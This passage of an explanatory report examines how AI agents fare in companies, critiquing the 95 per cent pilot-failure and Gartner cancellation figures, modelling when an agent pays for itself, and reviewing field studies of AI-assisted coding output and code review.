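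None of these measures changes who decides what to test, but public funding could. It could pay for tasks that no company has a reason to build, such as the legal and management work that existing benchmarks mostly leave out, and for regular re-runs by people with nothing to sell. But governments have their own interests, and a ministry may want evidence for a new law or a reason to avoid one. Public bodies also need access to unreleased models, which developers can withhold unless the law requires them to give it, so publicly funded testers would still need to stay on good terms with developers. Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute, for example, has relied on voluntary agreements with developers for much of its early testing.

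## Failed pilots, cancelled projects and agents in use

Benchmarks count failed attempts at tasks. Consultancies and university groups also publish failure rates for AI, but theirs count pilots, projects or whole companies. State of AI's *AI Failure Pattern Library*, a web page that collects such statistics, lists an 80 per cent failure rate for AI projects, a 95 per cent rate for generative AI pilots and a forecast that over 40 per cent of agent projects will be cancelled, all within a few lines. The figures refer to different events:

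- A pilot, which is a limited trial inside a company, fails when the company doesn't adopt the tool or, by a stricter definition, when the tool brings no measurable gain.
- A project fails when the company cancels it.
- An investment fails when the benefits don't cover the costs.

A failed pilot, a cancelled project and an agent in use can each occur without the others. A company may cancel a project whose agent passed nearly every task because a supplier offers the same service for less. One mid-sized firm paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool, but its lawyer kept drafting in ChatGPT and found the results better. The purchase was a poor investment, although the firm was still getting useful work from AI.

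### The 95 per cent figure

The lawyer's story comes from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), a report from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report is the source of the claim that 95 per cent of company AI pilots fail, which "spooked the stock market" in August 2025, according to *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025). In the first half of 2025 the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI initiatives. The table shows their main result as shares of all companies.

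| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95 per cent consists of every company without a successful custom tool. As the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) points out, most of these companies had never piloted one. Among the 20 per cent of all companies that had, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate was 75 per cent. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 20 per cent. Companies that looked at a custom tool and decided against it could arguably be included, since some of them probably judged that it wouldn't work. Including them raises the failure rate for custom tools to 92 per cent, but that figure covers unsuccessful sales pitches as well as unsuccessful pilots.

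Challapally and colleagues also define success in more than one way. Below the chart, success means that users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". In the appendix, it means use beyond the pilot phase with measurable indicators, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. Wiblin considers this an extremely high bar, because a tool that breaks even, or becomes profitable a year later, counts as a failure. BigDATAwire likewise objects that pilots with some benefit count as failures. But the bar is low in another way, because the chart relies on interviews rather than company accounts. Neither definition supports the report's opening claim that 95 per cent of organisations get "zero return".

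The sample is also very small. If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, as Wiblin believes, the 5 per cent is two or three companies. With three successes out of 52, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to 16 per cent. Counting only the companies that ran pilots, three successes out of about ten would give an interval of 11 to 60 per cent. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticises the chart for not explaining its sample sizes or how the groups relate to each other.

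Other figures in the report are hard to reconcile with the chart. According to MIT NANDA, tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time and tools built in-house about 33 per cent. Any mix of the two would have a deployment rate of at least about 33 per cent, more than the 25 per cent in the chart. Both results could be right if deployment was easier than successful implementation, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

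The researchers had a stake in the conclusion. They blame the failures mainly on tools that don't learn or remember, and name NANDA's own framework among the technologies that will decide which vendors succeed. Wiblin describes the four authors as an MIT professor and a postdoctoral fellow who work on agent frameworks, a Microsoft product manager for AI agents, and the founder of a start-up in the same field. The report names NANDA openly but has no conflict-of-interest statement.

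The Fortune (2025) article that spread the figure described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the numbers in the report. State of AI's page still gives the larger numbers. Wiblin adds that readers at the time had to request the report through an online form.

The 95 per cent figure is also weak evidence about agents. Most of the tools in question were custom software built on language models, and Challapally and colleagues recommend agents as the remedy. Their interviews do suggest that few companies were clearly benefiting from custom AI tools by mid-2025, while workers at over 90 per cent of the companies regularly used personal chatbots.

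### Gartner's forecast of cancellations

In June 2025 the consultancy Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40 per cent of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The press release doesn't explain how Gartner arrived at 40 per cent. Its only survey data come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about investment in agents, which did not cover cancellations. Of the attendees, 19 per cent said their organisation had invested significantly, 42 per cent conservatively and 8 per cent not at all, while 31 per cent were waiting or unsure.

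AlgeriaTech (2026) nevertheless treated the poll as the basis of the forecast and described it as covering over 3,400 organisations that had invested in agents. The respondents were individual attendees, and 39 per cent of them said they had made no investment, were waiting or were unsure. It is also unclear which projects the forecast covers. Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents offer real ones, so some of the cancelled "agent projects" may have involved ordinary chatbots.

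Gartner's Japanese branch was still presenting the forecast in August 2026, as DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) reports. Several newer surveys are relevant to it, though none measures the share of agent projects that companies have cancelled. Channel Dive reports on one by the advisory firm Solvd, in which more than half of 500 technology chiefs thought they were at least somewhat likely to shut down a pilot this year. Hale's *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals.

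Both results are percentages of companies, which can be much higher than percentages of projects. Suppose 100 companies run ten pilots each, and 60 of those companies stop one pilot. Then 60 per cent of the companies have stopped a pilot, but 6 per cent of the pilots have been stopped.

Cancelling a project can also be good management. Some companies in Solvd's survey start several pilots expecting some to fail. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 respondents and found that companies that track returns and regularly stop or cut back weak projects reported positive returns on 81 per cent of their AI initiatives. A cancellation rate of 40 per cent could therefore mean that the agents were bad, or that companies ended cheap experiments at the right time.

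Surveys of investment results vary even more. Only 3 per cent of organisations told Gartner that they had met their productivity and savings goals with AI (Moore, 2026, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*). But when BCG, another consultancy, surveyed 152 chief executives, nearly nine in ten reported cost or revenue benefits in targeted areas. Expressed as failure rates, these results would be 97 per cent and a little over 10 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since a company can benefit from AI and still miss its goals.

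### When an agent pays for itself

Whether an agent is worth using depends on its success rate, but also on the cost of checking its work and the harm from errors that the check misses. Suppose a person does the job again whenever the agent fails. The agent saves money if

p × V > C + (1 − p) × m × D

where p is the success rate, V is what it costs a person to do the job, C is the cost of running the agent and checking the result, m is the share of bad results that nobody catches in time, and D is the damage from each of these, on top of redoing the job. Solving for p gives the lowest success rate at which the agent breaks even:

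p = (C + m × D) ÷ (V + m × D)

The table applies this to two invented jobs. In the first, an agent fixes small bugs in a program, and reliable tests quickly show whether each fix works. In the second, an agent pays suppliers' invoices, and a mistake can send money to the wrong account.

| | Program repairs, tested | Invoices, unchecked | Invoices, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (p) | 60% | 95% | 95% |
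| Cost of a person doing the job (V) | $50 | $5 | $5 |
| Running and checking the agent (C) | $7 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Share of errors missed (m) | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Damage per missed error (D) | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Gain or loss per job | +$23.00 | −$5.75 | +$1.25 |
| Break-even success rate | 14% | 97.8% | 90% |

The repair agent saves $23 per repair even though it fails 40 per cent of the time, because a failure costs only $7 and the programmer then makes the repair they would have made anyway. The invoice agent fails only 5 per cent of the time but loses money, because its unchecked errors cost an average of $10 per invoice, twice what a clerk costs. A $2 check that catches nine errors in ten makes the invoice agent profitable.

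The calculation leaves out human error and the cost of setting up the agent. If the clerk also sends 2 per cent of payments to the wrong account, the present system costs an extra $4 per invoice, and the unchecked agent's loss falls to about $1.75. At a gain of $23 per repair, a company that spends $50,000 on set-up needs about 2,200 repairs to recover the money. A company with 500 repairs a year might reasonably cancel the project even though the agent works as expected.

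### A company that doubled its code submissions

The best field evidence on agents comes from programming, where every change leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

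The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI with that of developers whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that adopting AI increased output 1.46-fold. The rest of the growth occurred among all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it AI caused. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The gain from adopting AI was 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's code and 12 per cent in older parts, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

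The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The company merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down from 91 per cent. The 15 per cent it didn't merge isn't comparable with the much higher failure rates METR found when reviewers judged agents' first drafts, because developers had probably fixed or discarded much of the agents' bad work before submitting anything.

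The share of pull requests with any human review also fell, from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. A change is reversed only if somebody notices a fault, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per extra pull request. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool. Each developer produced about 14 extra pull requests a month at $61 each if AI accounts for only the 1.46-fold increase, or 23 at $37 each if it accounts for all of the growth. These costs exclude reviewers' time. The company was an unusually favourable setting, so He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

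### From more code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with records of their AI use. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete tools, 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. Finished work increased much less, with MIT Sloan reporting 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the paper found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

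They attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do, such as review. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra AI work would be useless without extra human work. As an illustration, suppose the two matter equally at the start:

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI effort rises by 180 per cent and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24 per cent. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 per cent. An agent's success rate on coding tasks could therefore improve greatly with little effect on how much software a company releases.

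Results from other field studies vary widely. In a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, cited by He and colleagues, engineers submitted roughly 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Microsoft sells the tool they used, GitHub Copilot, and engineers may use it most when they have the most code to write. A METR trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI on projects they knew well, although they believed they were faster. Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that METR's later estimates couldn't reliably establish the current gains. The 19 per cent figure is out of date for today's agents, but the developers' mistaken belief is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask companies whether AI has helped.

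Data on accepted contributions are mixed too. Studies that He and colleagues review found that projects merge agents' pull requests faster than people's but accept a smaller share of them. At the company with 802 developers, changes marked as AI-written were about as likely to be merged as others. One reason may be that a colleague had chosen the task and taken responsibility for the result. Staff may also have used AI for the safer changes.

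### Why rates in use differ from test rates

People can get a higher success rate from an agent than a benchmark does because they choose which tasks to give it. Suppose an agent passes 90 per cent of routine tasks and 30 per cent of awkward ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores 60 per cent. If nine in ten of a user's requests are routine, it succeeds 84 per cent of the time. If the user also rescues half of the failures by correcting the agent, the rate rises to 92 per cent. The same agent would still fail most of the awkward tasks that the user doesn't give it.

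Unclear requests, which most benchmarks avoid, lower an agent's success rate. If a fifth of the user's requests are vague and the agent is half as likely to succeed on them, its rate before any corrections falls from 84 to about 76 per cent.

Unnoticed errors make an agent's success rate look higher than it is. If users catch only half of the failures, an agent that succeeds 76 per cent of the time appears to succeed 88 per cent of the time. Outside a test, missed errors can also cause later failures. For example, a wrong figure stays in a spreadsheet, and the next task may depend on it.

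The chance of catching an error depends partly on how much people review the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes in the open-source projects of 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

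An agent's success also depends on how well its users know the work. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most, but only the experienced became more productive. The data end in 2024, before most of today's agents existed. If the pattern still holds, the same agent could succeed much more often with a senior programmer, who chooses its tasks well and catches its mistakes, than with a beginner.
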